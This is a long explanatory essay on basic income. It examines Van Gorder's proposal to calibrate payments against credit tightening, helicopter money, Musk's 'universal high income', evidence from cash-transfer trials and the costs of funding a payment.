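The institute's essay *UnAutomating the Economy* argues that when wages are the main way money reaches consumers, labour-saving machines also reduce consumer spending. Governments and central banks then encourage enough new borrowing and hiring to restore spending, even where the extra work is hardly needed. "We generate jobs and wages just to keep money flowing in the economy", Alex Howlett, Van Gorder's colleague, writes in ZNetwork. He would have a basic income supply that spending instead, so that employers drew people away from their leisure only for work worth the wage. He also objects that needless work wastes natural resources.

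Suppose 100 workers make everything a town buys, and new machines let 80 of them make the same amount. A central bank might cut interest rates until builders hire the other 20 to put up holiday homes. With a basic income, the town could instead go without the homes and let 20 people stop working. The better choice depends on whether the homes are worth more to their buyers than the time is to the workers. Howlett expects the time will often be worth more, but he doesn't estimate how many jobs exist mainly to give people an income.

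Calling such jobs unnecessary goes too far, because somebody chose to pay for the holiday homes. A more careful complaint is that cheap credit favours jobs producing things people buy with loans, such as houses and office blocks, over jobs producing things poorer households would buy if they had more money, such as dental care. The argument also overstates the role of wages, since about 40% of American personal income comes from other sources.

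An article published by GE argues instead that jobs have survived so much automation because factories that become more efficient keep their staff on the same hours and make more goods. Employment figures don't show which explanation is right. Unemployment of 4% could mean that policy keeps creating jobs to distribute income, or that consumers want what those jobs produce. A better test is whether people who receive money without conditions give up much work, and whether anyone misses what that work produced.

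### The procedure

Van Gorder sets out the method in a paper that Suncho, a user of the forum Hacker News, posted there as *Calibrated Basic Income by Derek Van Gorder*. It has four steps:

1. The government starts paying everyone any amount above zero, such as $10 a month.
2. It raises the payment gradually.
3. The central bank tightens credit as the payments add to spending, so that total spending doesn't outrun production.
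4. The government stops at what Van Gorder calls the "maximum-sustainable level".

The plan needs no new tax and no cut in existing benefits, because higher borrowing costs reduce other spending, which makes room for the payments. It also need not increase the money supply. Banks create deposits when they lend, so if they lend less, deposits created by the government's payments can replace the ones that banks would have created.

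A simple equation shows how the payment and the interest rate fit together:

A + mP − bR = Y*

Y* is potential output and P is total payments. R is the interest rate, m is the share of the payments that people spend, and b is how much spending falls when the rate rises by one point. A is what people and firms would spend with no payments and an interest rate of zero. Suppose the economy is already at its potential, people spend 70 cents of each extra dollar, and each point on interest rates cuts other spending by 1% of GDP. For the United States in 2025, the sums would be roughly these:

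| Monthly payment per person | Cost, % of GDP | Extra spending, % of GDP | Rise in interest rates needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 points |
| $500 | 6.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 points |
| $1,000 | 13.2 | 9.2 | 9.2 points |

If interest rates started at 4%, the $1,000 payment would push them to about 13%, a level last seen in the early 1980s. Actual responses to interest rates are uncertain and probably less regular than this, so the figures give only a rough sense of scale.

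Every row of the table keeps spending equal to potential output. The government therefore can't use price stability alone to choose a payment, because the central bank can offset a small payment or a fairly large one. The government needs another test to set the maximum, such as the payment at which the economy produces the most consumer goods, or the one at which borrowers start to default in large numbers. Choosing that test is partly a political decision about how much investment to give up for consumption.

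Tight credit also raises the government's interest bill. American federal debt held by the public is roughly as large as a year's GDP, so each extra percentage point of interest eventually adds about 1% of GDP to that bill. With the $500 payment, the extra interest would be 4.6% of GDP a year, on top of the 6.6% for the payments themselves. Most of the interest would go to people who are already wealthy.

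Borrowers would bear much of the burden. A commenter in Suncho's thread points out that young people from poor families often can't buy a home without a mortgage, while rich people's children can. Firms borrow too. In Awal and Hashmi's simulation of a $10,000 annual payment, more people start businesses, but higher borrowing costs sharply reduce how much each owner can invest. That payment relies on higher taxes, so the simulation doesn't test Van Gorder's method directly, but higher borrowing costs would reduce investment under that method too. Less investment would also lower future potential output, and therefore the payment the economy could support.

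The case is much stronger in a slump. If the economy produces 5% less than it could and the central bank has already cut rates to the lower bound, payments can fill the gap without tightening. They also reach people whom cheap loans don't help. Late 2026 would have been a poor time to start, because the American economy had little slack and the central bank would have had to tighten from the first payment.

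### Paying with new money

Economists use "helicopter money" to mean one-off payments that a central bank funds by creating money. Milton Friedman introduced the image in 1969, when he imagined a helicopter dropping banknotes on a community. Helicopter money differs from quantitative easing, in which a central bank creates money to buy bonds from investors. The investors exchange their bonds for deposits of the same value, so nobody becomes richer directly. Ellen Brown, writing for Common Dreams (2017), proposed a basic income that worked like quantitative easing for the real economy instead of for banks.

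| | Who gets the money | When | What holds down inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative easing | Investors who sell bonds | Mostly in slumps | The central bank sells bonds or raises rates |
| Helicopter money | Households | Once, or a few times | The central bank raises rates later |
| Van Gorder's basic income | Every individual | Every month | Tighter credit throughout |

A one-off payment suits a temporary shortage of spending because it ends by itself. A permanent payment keeps adding to spending after the slump is over, so policymakers have to offset it every year. *Post-COVID Inflation & the Monetary Policy Dilemma* (2023) calls American pandemic support "Helicopter Money", but the term is only loosely accurate because the Treasury borrowed to pay for the cheques while the Federal Reserve separately bought government bonds.

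Creating money also usually costs the government interest. New money ends up as deposits that commercial banks hold at the central bank, and the Federal Reserve pays interest on those deposits. At 4% interest, $1 trillion of new money costs the Fed $40 billion a year, about what the Treasury would pay on short-term loans. Creating money saves a lot only when interest rates are close to zero or the central bank stops paying interest on those deposits.

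Some advocates would still make money creation routine. A University of Bath (2024) blog post argued that governments should fund spending directly with new money and limit it by the state of the economy rather than the size of the debt. Crocker's *Universal basic income and macro models* draws on the British simulation by Kőműves and colleagues, in which a money-funded payment raised GDP without destabilizing the economy. But the simulation is weak evidence about how much a government could fund this way, because the payment was only about £100 a month and most extra spending raises output in a demand-led model.

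### Finding the limit

The Greshm Institute's *There's Only One Way to Pay for a Basic Income* argues that production limits how large a basic income can be, because there will be inflation if firms can't make enough for consumers to buy. In practice, some industries reach that limit long before others. Suppose a town has idle bakery ovens but no empty flats, and each household spends half of a new $100 payment on bread and half on trying to get a better flat. The bakery hires staff and bakes more, but the other $50 goes to landlords as higher rent because tenants are bidding for the same flats.

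Housing makes up about a third of the American consumer price index, so a 6% rise in rents adds about two points to inflation even if no other price changes. A government that followed the overall index would stop raising the basic income while bakeries could still produce more bread. Building more flats would then raise the limit on the payment more than any change to the payment itself.

Inflation also lags behind excess spending. Suppose the government raises the monthly payment by $10 every month, and excess spending takes 18 months to show up clearly in prices. By then the payment is $180 a month too high, an excess equal to 2.4% of American GDP. Raising it by $10 every quarter instead would reduce the overshoot to $60, but the payment would take more than twelve years to reach $500. Tariffs and energy prices can raise inflation too, so officials might hold back a payment that wasn't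 causing it.

The government could instead estimate potential output and compare it with actual output. Economists usually estimate potential output from past growth, unemployment and inflation. These estimates are already unreliable, as the Roosevelt Institute's estimate of the gap in 2016 shows, and a basic income would make them less reliable by changing how much people work. For example, someone who leaves a job to care for a parent doesn't count as unemployed, but the economy can produce less for sale. If people cut their hours by 3% when workers receive 60% of income, output falls by about 1.8%. If the payment also raises spending by 2%, the gap between spending and output is about 3.8%.

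How much less people would work is disputed. Luduvice, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, models a payment of $1,000 a month funded by a consumption tax and finds that employment and output fall. Howlett wouldn't object to lower employment, since he wants people to work less. But fewer goods for sale would lower the maximum payment, and neither GDP nor inflation measures whether the extra leisure was worth the lost output. Officials could watch job vacancies and pay in essential work, such as nursing, for signs that too many people had left.

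### Who would set the payment, and whether it could fall

Rasoolinejad (2019), in *Universal Basic Income*, proposes tying the payment to the inflation rate and having an institution independent of the executive branch set it. He sees it as an addition to the Federal Reserve's tools, especially useful in countries with long periods of falling prices. Politicians would have reason to raise the payment before an election, and a similar concern is the usual argument for independent central banks. But changing the payment moves far more public money than most central bank decisions, and in the United States only Congress can authorise spending. Congress could set the formula in law and leave an agency to apply it.

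Cutting the payment would be harder than raising it. A 10% cut in a $500 monthly payment takes $600 a year from everyone. That is 10% of income for someone who has nothing else, but about 0.3% for someone earning $180,000. If rising energy prices had caused the inflation, the poorest would lose income just as their bills went up.

Governments can make such cuts, but they risk a political backlash. In 2016 Alaska's governor, Bill Walker, vetoed about half the money for the state's annual dividend, leaving each resident with $1,022. Two years later Mike Dunleavy won the governorship after promising to pay dividends in full. Van Gorder's approach avoids most cuts by having the central bank respond to inflation while the payment stays the same. A fixed payment would also shrink in real terms as prices rose, by about 3.6% a year at the inflation rate of November 2026. If a larger reduction were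 needed, a government could protect a basic amount and vary only a top-up, as long as people knew in advance which part it might cut.

### The case for ordinary policy

Most economists would say that governments already have tools for managing total spending. MMTUK's *Income Security is not Economic Stabilisation* describes, and then criticises, the usual arrangement, in which central banks are responsible for controlling inflation and government budgets are considered poorly suited to fine adjustments. The Federal Reserve meets eight times a year and can reverse a decision at the next meeting without cutting the income people use for rent. Unemployment insurance and income taxes also respond automatically to a downturn.

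The US Congress's Joint Economic Committee argued in 2020 that better economic policy might have prevented many past recessions, including the Great Recession that began in 2007. If so, officials used their existing tools badly, and they might use a new one badly too. But American unemployment stayed at 8% or more for over three years from early 2009, even though interest rates were near zero throughout. Direct payments would have helped, but temporary ones could have been enough, so the experience supports helicopter money more than a permanent basic income.

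Howlett's complaint is different because he rejects full employment as a goal. In Audible's interview *Alex Howlett*, he asks how far it makes sense for people to be workers at all. Showing that interest rates can keep everyone employed doesn't answer him, but his case then depends on the value of free time rather than on a shortage of customers.

### Elon Musk's "universal high income"

On 17 April 2026 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, called for a "universal high income" through federal cheques as the best response to unemployment from AI. He said this would not cause inflation because AI and robots would raise output by much more than the money supply grew (The Washington Times 2026). Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a shocking message on AI and robots* explains that, on this logic, falling prices become the bigger danger. But at a White House event in September, he argued that AI would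 increase demand for human labour (Hilotin 2026, *Elon Musk*), which would remove much of his reason for the cheques.

His inflation claim is arithmetically correct if its conditions hold. If the amount of money grows by 10%, output grows by 15% and money changes hands at the same speed, prices fall by about 4%. But paying everyone $3,000 a month would cost $12.3 trillion a year. American GDP of about $31 trillion and a velocity of money of 1.41 imply a money supply of about $22 trillion. If the government created all the money for the payments, the money supply would grow by 56% in the first year, and output would have to grow by the same percentage to keep prices steady.

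Even the 18% annual growth in Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario would allow a payment of only about $970 a month in the first year, and only if banks created no new money by lending. Actual growth in the third quarter of 2026 was 4.3% at an annual rate, with inflation well above zero. AI may bring the abundance Musk expects, but a government doesn't have to count on it. It could start with a small payment and raise it only as inflation allowed, which is close to what Van Gorder proposes.

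Sanjeev Sanyal, a former adviser to India's finance ministry, rejects Musk's premise. He wrote on X that output won't grow faster than money or demand, and that the scheme would "bankrupt any government that attempts it", according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs ‘universal high income’ to combat AI job losses*. But a government that pays in its own currency would face inflation before bankruptcy. Widerquist, a philosopher who has long campaigned for a basic income, calls Musk's forecast possible but "wishful thinking" in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*. He also wants the highest payment that the economy can sustain, but he would make room for it by taxing richer people so that they spend less. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, likewise suggests taxes on relevant companies or on capital gains, as Knight (2026) reports in *Basic Income is proposed by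 several AI leaders*.

Musk's claim is weakest for things robots can't easily make more of. Semafor's *Elon Musk wants to give everyone “universal high income”* summed up his idea as everyone living the good life "in a penthouse, of course", but the number of buildings limits the supply of penthouses. Land is limited too. Suppose a house costs $400,000, of which $160,000 is for the land. If robots halve the cost of construction, the price drops to $280,000. But if people with higher incomes bid up the land by 75%, the house costs $400,000 again. Robots could build upwards or on cheaper land where planning rules allow it, but many people would still want to live near the same schools and city centres.

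Energy could be a tighter limit at first, since data centres and robot factories need power before they produce much. Some economists expect energy demand and supply bottlenecks to raise prices in the near term, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Advocates Universal High Income Government Checks*. Power stations and grid connections take years to build, but AI might eventually make energy cheaper.

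Average prices could therefore fall while some families' costs rose. If machine-made goods became 20% cheaper and rents rose 15%, a household that spends half its money on machine-made goods and a third on rent would pay 5% less overall. One that spends 30% on machine-made goods and 60% on rent would pay 3% more.

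## What cash payments have done to spending, prices and work

Charities, governments and researchers have paid people cash without conditions in many places, and economists have measured what happened to spending, prices and work.

### One-time payments in Kenya

Between 2014 and 2017 the charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households in Siaya County, a rural area of western Kenya. Households qualified if they had thatched roofs, as about a third did. The money came in three instalments over eight months and equalled about 75% of what a recipient household usually spent in a year.

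Most trials compare people who got money with people who didn't, so they miss any effect on neighbours. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial designed to measure that effect. The researchers sorted 653 villages into groups. In some groups, chosen at random, GiveDirectly paid the eligible households in two-thirds of the villages, and in the others only one-third. The researchers could then compare areas that received a lot of money with areas that received little, and look separately at families who received none.

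Eighteen months after the payments began, families who received nothing were spending 13% more as a result, about the same increase as among recipients. Their incomes had risen, mostly because local employers were paying out more in wages, and they had not borrowed or run down their savings. Business sales rose by 65% in villages that received payments and by 48% in villages that didn't.

Prices rose by only 0.1% on average, and by less than 1% even when the most money was arriving, although the payments equalled about 15% of a year's output in the villages that received them. Egger and colleagues suggest that prices stayed stable because many businesses had time to spare. The typical shop or workshop had one person working in it, and the average business outside farming saw 1.9 customers an hour. A miller who spends half the day waiting for customers can grind more grain without a second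 mill. The researchers call this explanation speculative, but it fits their finding that firms sold much more while investing only a little more.

They also estimated a multiplier. Recipients spent about 93 cents of each dollar within 27 months, counting lasting goods such as radios and furniture, and about 76 cents of it paid for things that local people had produced. A gift adds nothing to output until somebody spends it, so the sum starts at 0.76 instead of 1:

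0.76 + 0.76² + 0.76³ + … = 0.76 / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 3.2

Measuring spending and incomes directly gave estimates of 2.6 and 2.5. These are imprecise, partly because the researchers had little data on the first months after the payments, when households probably spent the most.

An American basic income should not be expected to match the Kenyan multiplier of 2.5. Donors from outside the area funded the Kenyan transfers, so no local household paid tax for them. The transfers were less than 0.1% of Kenya's GDP, so the central bank had no reason to respond. Few economies have as much idle capacity as the Kenyan villages, where shopkeepers waited half an hour for a customer.

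The gains seem to last for some years. GiveDirectly's *What we know so far about the long-term impacts of cash* (2026) reports early results in which recipients still spent about 12% more than similar households up to seven years later. These results are unpublished, and the account of them is the charity's own. The charity also describes a one-time grant in Uganda whose effect on earnings had largely faded after nine years because people who had received nothing caught up.

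A study pooling evidence from 72 cash programmes in low- and middle-income countries found that recipients, on average, spent, earned and worked more (reported in Knight, 2026, *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis*). GiveDirectly is now paying as many as 230,000 adults in Malawi about $700 each (Knight, 2026, *The World's Largest Unconditional Cash Transfer Is Building an Economy*). Villagers have opened a food stall and a cinema, but there are no measured results yet.

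### A twelve-year basic income

GiveDirectly has also tested something much closer to a basic income. In 2018 it began paying every adult in some Kenyan villages about $22.50 a month and promised to continue for 12 years. Adults in other villages got the same monthly payment for only two years, or the two-year total as a lump sum. For *Universal Basic Income* (2023), Banerjee, Faye and colleagues surveyed the villages in late 2019 and early 2020, when adults in all three groups had received roughly the same amount.

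In the 12-year villages, the number of non-farm businesses rose by 25%, and their revenue after costs nearly doubled. Most of the growth was in shops. Household spending rose by about 5%, almost all of it on food. There was no clear change in consumer prices, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a meaningful rise or fall.

People worked about as much as before, but they spent fewer hours as hired farm labourers and more hours running their own businesses. Hired employment in the villages did not fall, which suggests that workers from outside took the jobs that recipients left. Pay rose in farming and construction.

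The two-year payments helped businesses noticeably less than the longer-lasting payments, even though both groups had received the same amount of money by then. People who know that a payment will continue may be more willing to take risks with it or save up for equipment. Most American trials are closer to the two-year payments, so they may understate how much a permanent payment would help small businesses.

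Of the Kenyan results, the rise in land values looks least like free extra output. Respondents' estimates of what their land was worth rose by more than the total cash they had received, although they had not acquired any more land. Part of the increase reflects new buildings and improvements, but some of it probably reflects what people expected others to pay for land in a village with a basic income. Rising land prices would be more of a concern for tenants in an American city than for Kenyan farmers who own their plots.

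### The American pandemic cheques

The United States sent cash to most of its population three times during the pandemic. The payments were $1,200 per adult and $500 per child in March 2020, $600 per person in December 2020 and $1,400 per person in March 2021 (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026, *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*). They totaled about $800 billion. Single people earning more than $75,000 got less or nothing.

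American households spent a smaller share of their pandemic stimulus payments than Kenyan households spent of their cash transfers, at least at first. Scott Baker and colleagues tracked bank accounts in 2020 and found that people spent 25 to 40 cents of each dollar within weeks. In a survey by Olivier Coibion, Yuriy Gorodnichenko and Michael Weber, people said they spent about 40% of the first cheque, saved 30% and used 30% to pay off debt. Raj Chetty and colleagues estimated that households earning more than $78,000 spent only about $45 of each $600 they received in January 2021, while poorer households spent far more.

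A basic income that replaced lost wages would probably raise spending more than the pandemic relief cheques did, because many people who got the cheques had kept their jobs, and in 2020 they could not go to restaurants or travel. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco estimated that Americans had built up about $2.1 trillion of extra savings by August 2021, from all kinds of relief and from spending less, and had used them up by early 2024.

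Inflation rose from 1.4% in January 2021 to a peak of 9.1% in June 2022, and economists still disagree about how much the relief contributed. Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, warned in February 2021 that the planned package was at least three times the shortfall in output. Òscar Jordà and colleagues at the San Francisco Fed later compared the United States with other rich countries and estimated that its larger relief spending might have added about 3 percentage points to inflation by the end of 2021. Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard attributed most of the early rise to energy and food prices and to shortages of particular goods. The euro area sent out no comparable cheques, and its inflation still reached 10.6%.

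These findings conflict less than the argument suggests. Demand can cause a shortage, and Americans who had money but few places to go bought cars and furniture faster than factories could supply them. But the 3 points cover all relief spending, and the cheques were only about a sixth of that, so their effect was probably much smaller. The 2021 cheques are still the best warning about timing, because they were funded by borrowing and arrived when the economy was already recovering and interest rates were near zero.

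### Permanent payments in Alaska and Iran

Alaska has paid every resident an equal yearly dividend since 1982, out of a fund the state built with oil money. The dividend was $1,606 in 2019. Because everyone gets it, its effect on employment includes any jobs created by the extra spending, which would not show up in a trial with a few hundred recipients.

Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022) compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states whose employment had followed a similar path before 1982. They found no effect on the share of people with jobs, while the share working part time rose by 1.8 percentage points. Some people may have cut their hours while shops and restaurants hired others to serve more customers. Their data give some support to this, since employment seemed to fall in industries that sell outside the state but not in those that serve Alaskans.

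Corinth and Mayhew cite a study by Robert Feinberg and Daniel Kuehn which found that the dividend does reduce work, by roughly 1.5% when it raises income by 10%. They also cite research which found that casino profits shared among members of the Eastern Cherokee had no effect on parents' employment.

Lorenz Kueng (2018) studied how Alaskans spend the dividend, using records from a personal finance website. On average, they spent about 25 cents of each dollar on everyday goods and services within three months. Households with high incomes and plenty of savings reacted most, spending more than half. For a family earning $200,000, a few thousand dollars is too little to plan around, so spending it at once does them little harm. Poorer families have more reason to spread the money over the year. The result suggests that rich households don't always spend a smaller share of a payment than poorer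 ones. But the dividend is small and predictable, unlike a shift of several points of national income from workers to owners.

Iran's payments were far larger. In December 2010 the government sharply raised the subsidised prices of fuel and bread and began paying compensation to almost everyone. Each person received 455,000 rials a month, about $45 at the time, and the payments equalled about 29% of the median household's income. Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei (2018) found no evidence that the payments made people in general work less. Some people in their twenties worked less, perhaps to study, while some service workers increased their hours, perhaps because the money let them expand a small business.

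Iran provides less evidence about how cash payments affect prices. Inflation passed 30% within a few years, but over the same period the fuel reform, foreign sanctions and a collapsing currency all pushed prices up, and the government partly relied on the central bank to cover the payments. Nobody can cleanly separate these causes. The payment stayed fixed in rials, so it lost most of its value.

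### Work in the American trials

The most thorough American trial was run by OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, helped to fund. From November 2020 to October 2023 it gave 1,000 people in and around Dallas and Chicago $1,000 a month, and a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40 and had low or modest incomes. The $1,000 payment raised average household income by about 40%. According to Pathways to Work, a US government database of evidence, 58% of participants had a job at the start.

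Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024, revised January 2026) report in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* that the payment lowered participation in work by 4.1 percentage points. Recipients and their partners each worked one to two hours a week less. They mostly used the time for leisure, and the researchers could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare or job hunting. Recipients didn't get better jobs, although some could afford to look for longer. Their periods without work lasted 0.8 months longer than the comparison group's 7.8 months.

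For each dollar that a household received, it earned about 28 cents less, leaving 72 cents of extra income. A companion study of the same people, by Alexander Bartik and colleagues, found that spending rose by $300 to $330 a month. After allowing for purchases that people forget to report, they estimated that households spent roughly 65 to 80 cents of each dollar they received. These households therefore spent nearly all of the extra income that remained after they cut their working hours. Mureithi notes that over half of the extra spending went on essentials such as food, housing and transport.

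Elizabeth Rhodes, who directed the research, told Quartz's *AI is coming for our jobs* that "the average effects across outcomes were limited". Well-being improved in the first year and then returned to the comparison group's level.

Many smaller trials have reported better results for employment. Corinth and Mayhew of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, counted 122 American pilots between 2017 and 2025, of which only 30 assigned people at random and published results on employment. In those 30, the payments raised the share of people with jobs by 0.8 percentage points on average, but in the four largest they lowered it by 3.2 points.

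| Trial | People paid | Monthly payment | Length | Change in share with a job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 3,202 | $1,000 | 12 months | −4 points |
| Chelsea, Massachusetts | 1,067 | about $300 | 9 months | +0.2 points |
| OpenResearch | 1,000 | $1,000 | 36 months | −4.1 points |
| Compton, California | 695 | about $450 | 24 months | −5 points |

Small trials can't settle the question because chance affects their results too much. Half of the 30 trials had 151 recipients or fewer. With 151 recipients, a comparison group of 175 and about half of each group employed, chance alone can produce an employment gap of 11 percentage points in either direction. A real fall of 4 points would often go unnoticed or look like a rise. The trials also lost touch with 37% of their participants on average, and the Los Angeles trial lost 55%. The results would be biased if people who found good jobs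 were more or less likely than others to keep answering surveys.

*Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), a review of more than 40 pilots by the campaign group Economic Security Project, concludes instead that cash strengthens employment. In Seattle, for example, the share of participants with jobs rose from 37% to 66%. But this rise was not measured against a comparison group, and many people who are out of work when a programme starts would have found a job anyway. In Ithaca, New York, the Economic Security Project reports a 10-point rise in full-time work, while Corinth and Mayhew estimate that the pilot had no effect on whether people had a job. Both could be right if some people moved from part-time to full-time work.

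A few of the positive results come with a comparison group. In a trial with 200 recipients in Arlington, Virginia, recipients' median monthly income from work rose by 36%, compared with 9% for people who got no payments.

A program in Ann Arbor, Michigan, gave entrepreneurs with low to moderate incomes $528 a month for two years, and researchers reported mixed results, according to WDIV Local 4's *Study finds mixed impact from Ann Arbor’s guaranteed basic income program* (2026). In the San Francisco Bay Area, pilots that Google helped to fund paid about $1,300 a month for a year. Eli Tan, a New York Times reporter who followed some of the recipients, described how they used the money in Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026). One recipient supported her young son, and later also her mother and sister, while she attended community college. Other families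 went out to dinner or took their children to an amusement park. These accounts cover only a few recipients, and there are no published measurements of how the Bay Area payments affected work.

### Finland and Germany

In 2017 and 2018, Finland's government paid 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people €560 a month, about what they already received in unemployment benefit, and let them keep the money if they found a job. The trial therefore tested the removal of a penalty on working, unlike OpenResearch's trial, which tested the effect of extra income.

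Employment barely differed between the two groups in the first year. In the second, recipients worked about six days more than the comparison group. The government tightened the rules for unemployed people in general at the start of 2018, so the trial can't show how much of that small gain came from the basic income.

A German trial gave 122 people €1,200 a month for three years from June 2021 and compared them with nearly 1,600 others. All were aged 21 to 40, lived alone and had middle incomes. The results, published in April 2025, showed that both groups worked about 40 hours a week throughout, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest fall in hours. Recipients saved around a third of the money. The German participants had steadier jobs than the Americans in the OpenResearch trial, most of whom were poor and more than half of whom were parents.

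### Bandoch and Corinth's objection

On 18 November 2026, shortly after Democrats won control of Congress, Bandoch and Corinth, researchers at free-market think tanks, urged the new majority to reject a basic income. In *Universal Basic Income Could Worsen Inflation and Reduce Employment* (2026), they argue that nationwide payments could cost trillions of dollars a year, bring back high inflation and weaken the incentive to work. They expect the policy to leave the people it is meant to help worse off, and would rather fund work incentives, training and apprenticeships.

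The best American evidence supports the view that cash payments reduce work, though the effect is moderate. As a rough illustration, suppose everyone responded as the OpenResearch households did and earned 28 cents less for each dollar received. A payment of $500 a month to every American would cost about 6.6% of GDP, so earnings would fall by about 1.8% of GDP, a little less than an ordinary year's growth. That could be an overestimate, because people with better jobs may react less. It could also be an underestimate, because the fall in earnings grew over the three years of the trial, and because nobody in it paid the taxes that a national scheme would need, which would also reduce the reward for working.

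Whether cash payments cause inflation depends on how the government funds them and on the state of the economy. If the government had started borrowing about $2 trillion a year in November 2026 to pay everyone $500 a month, the payments would very probably have caused inflation, because the economy had little slack. The experience of 2021 supports this. A tax-funded payment would have added much less to total spending. In a slump, when shops and factories are idle, the evidence from Kenya is more relevant than the evidence from the American cheques.

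Bandoch and Corinth also say that a basic income would hold back upward mobility. OpenResearch found no improvement in recipients' jobs and no significant rise in degrees. This is evidence against the idea that cash alone helps people move up, but it doesn't show that cash holds them back.

Their alternatives work best when employers are hiring. An apprenticeship is of little use if a machine does the job by the time the apprentice finishes. Nine months earlier, Corinth and Mayhew warned in a review that results from the pilots might not apply to a labour market that AI had transformed. That is an equally good reason for caution whether the results are used to argue for or against a basic income.

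### What trials cannot show

The 122 American pilots paid out $481 million in total. A basic income of $500 a month for every American would pay out that much about every two hours. No pilot was nearly large enough to change national prices or wages. A family in Dallas with an extra $1,000 a month can outbid its neighbours for a better flat without affecting rents in the city, but if every family had the extra money, rents would probably rise.

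The pilots also included only people who received more than they paid in, because the money came from donors or from public budgets to which participants contributed very little. No trial has observed anyone like the richest adult in the hypothetical town, who pays more than he receives, so none has measured how much such people cut their spending.

Temporary payments may also affect work differently from permanent ones. Someone who knows the money will stop after three years has good reason to keep a job, which could make a trial understate the long-run effect. But the same person might take a course or a break during those three years, which would make the trial overstate it. Over decades, a permanent payment could also change what people expect of each other, such as whether neighbours think it odd for a healthy 30-year-old not to work. Alaska's dividend has lasted long enough to have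 had such effects, but it's too small to live on.

None of the American trials took place during a long shortage of jobs. Unemployment reached 14.8% in April 2020, but it had fallen most of the way back by the time most of the trials began. The same fall in working hours can have very different consequences when jobs are scarce.

Suppose a town has 100 people who want work and a job for each of them. It introduces a basic income, and four people stop working. Employers have nobody to replace them, so the town produces about 4% less while its households have more money to spend, and prices rise. Employers may raise pay to bring some of the four back, which would recover part of the lost output.

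In another town, machines have taken over some of the work, leaving only 90 jobs for the 100 people. When the basic income begins, four workers leave and four of the ten unemployed people take their places, so the town produces as much as before and unemployment falls from ten to six. The extra spending may even lead shops to hire some of those six. A small trial that compared recipients with everyone else could show the same 4-point fall in employment in both towns, because it would not follow the people who took over the jobs. The Kenyan villages were more like the second town, since outsiders took over the farm work that recipients gave up.

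Real economies lie somewhere between these towns, and the effect on output also depends on whether unemployed people have the skills to replace those who stop working. The United States in late 2026 looked more like the town with full employment, so a basic income large enough to reduce work would have reduced output somewhat. If automation left many people without jobs, the loss would be smaller, but only for work that an unemployed person or a machine could take over. If a clerk earning $20 an hour stops working and software can do the same job for $22, the economy loses about $2 an hour. If a nurse retires early and nobody with her skills is available to replace her, patients go without care.

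## Paying for a basic income as wages shrink

The basic income trials gave out money that others had already raised. A national basic income would need new funding every year, and most governments raise much of their revenue by taxing wages, which automation might reduce.

### What $1,000 a month would cost

The United States has about 270 million adults. Paying each of them $1,000 a month would have a gross cost of $3.24 trillion a year, which is a little over 10% of GDP and about 62% of federal revenue in the 2025 fiscal year. An estimate for a smaller payment supports this figure. In September 2026 President Trump promised every adult citizen a single payment of $5,000 if his party kept control of Congress. *$5,000 Dividends Would Cost $1.2 Trillion* (2026), by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a fiscal watchdog, puts the cost at just over $1.2 trillion. Paying the same citizens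 $12,000 each would cost about $2.9 trillion, and the rest of the $3.24 trillion would go to adults who aren't citizens.

Borrowing that much every year isn't realistic. CRFB's figures imply a deficit of about $1.9 trillion in 2027 without the dividend, and the basic income would push it above $5 trillion, or about 15% of GDP. The national debt had passed $40 trillion by August 2026, and servicing it had cost about $1.05 trillion in eleven months, according to Fortune (2026).

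If taxes pay for the scheme, much of the money goes back to the people who paid it. A flat tax on all personal income would need a rate of 12.4%. Someone with an income of $50,000 would pay $6,200 and receive $12,000. People would break even at about $97,000, the average personal income per adult. That average is well above typical pay because it includes benefits and investment income.

Suppose the 70% of adults with below-average incomes receive 35% of all income. They would get 70% of the payments and pay 35% of the tax, so they would gain about $1.1 trillion, or 3.6% of GDP. This is the net cost, the money that moves from richer people to poorer ones. The other $2.1 trillion returns to the people who paid it in tax.

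Advocates usually quote the net cost, which measures how much income changes hands, while critics usually quote the gross cost, which determines the tax rate. An adult with an income of $97,000 breaks even under the scheme but keeps 12 cents less of each extra dollar she earns.

Withdrawing the payment quickly as income rises can make a scheme's net cost much lower. In *The Falling Cost of Basic Income in the United States, 1967-2024*, Rossbach and Widerquist estimate the net cost of $16,000 per adult and $8,000 per child at $783.7 billion, or 2.67% of GDP. The payment is larger than $1,000 a month, but with a 50% tax rate, a single adult stops gaining at an income of $32,000. A worker on $20,000 would lose 50 cents of each extra dollar instead of 12 cents. An earlier article, *The Cost of Basic Income*, put the net cost of a $20,000 payment at $1.8 trillion, about a third of its gross cost.

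Rossbach and Widerquist also find that a poverty-line basic income would have cost a net 9.35% of GDP in 1967. That share has since fallen because the poverty line rises only with prices, while the economy has grown much faster.

### Replacing existing benefits

Cutting other benefits would cover only a small part of the gross cost unless the cuts included Social Security. Food assistance, Supplemental Security Income (SSI, a payment to poor people who are old or disabled), the Earned Income Tax Credit and the refundable part of the child tax credit together cost roughly $300 billion a year, less than a tenth of the $3.24 trillion gross cost.

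Some of the poorest families would lose money if a basic income replaced their existing benefits. A single mother with two children who earns $15,000 a year can receive about $6,000 from the Earned Income Tax Credit, $1,900 from the child credit and perhaps $7,000 in food assistance. Replacing all three with a basic income of $12,000 would leave her nearly $3,000 a year worse off. A disabled person who receives the full federal SSI payment of $994 a month would gain $6 a month if the basic income replaced SSI alone, and would lose money if it replaced food assistance as well.

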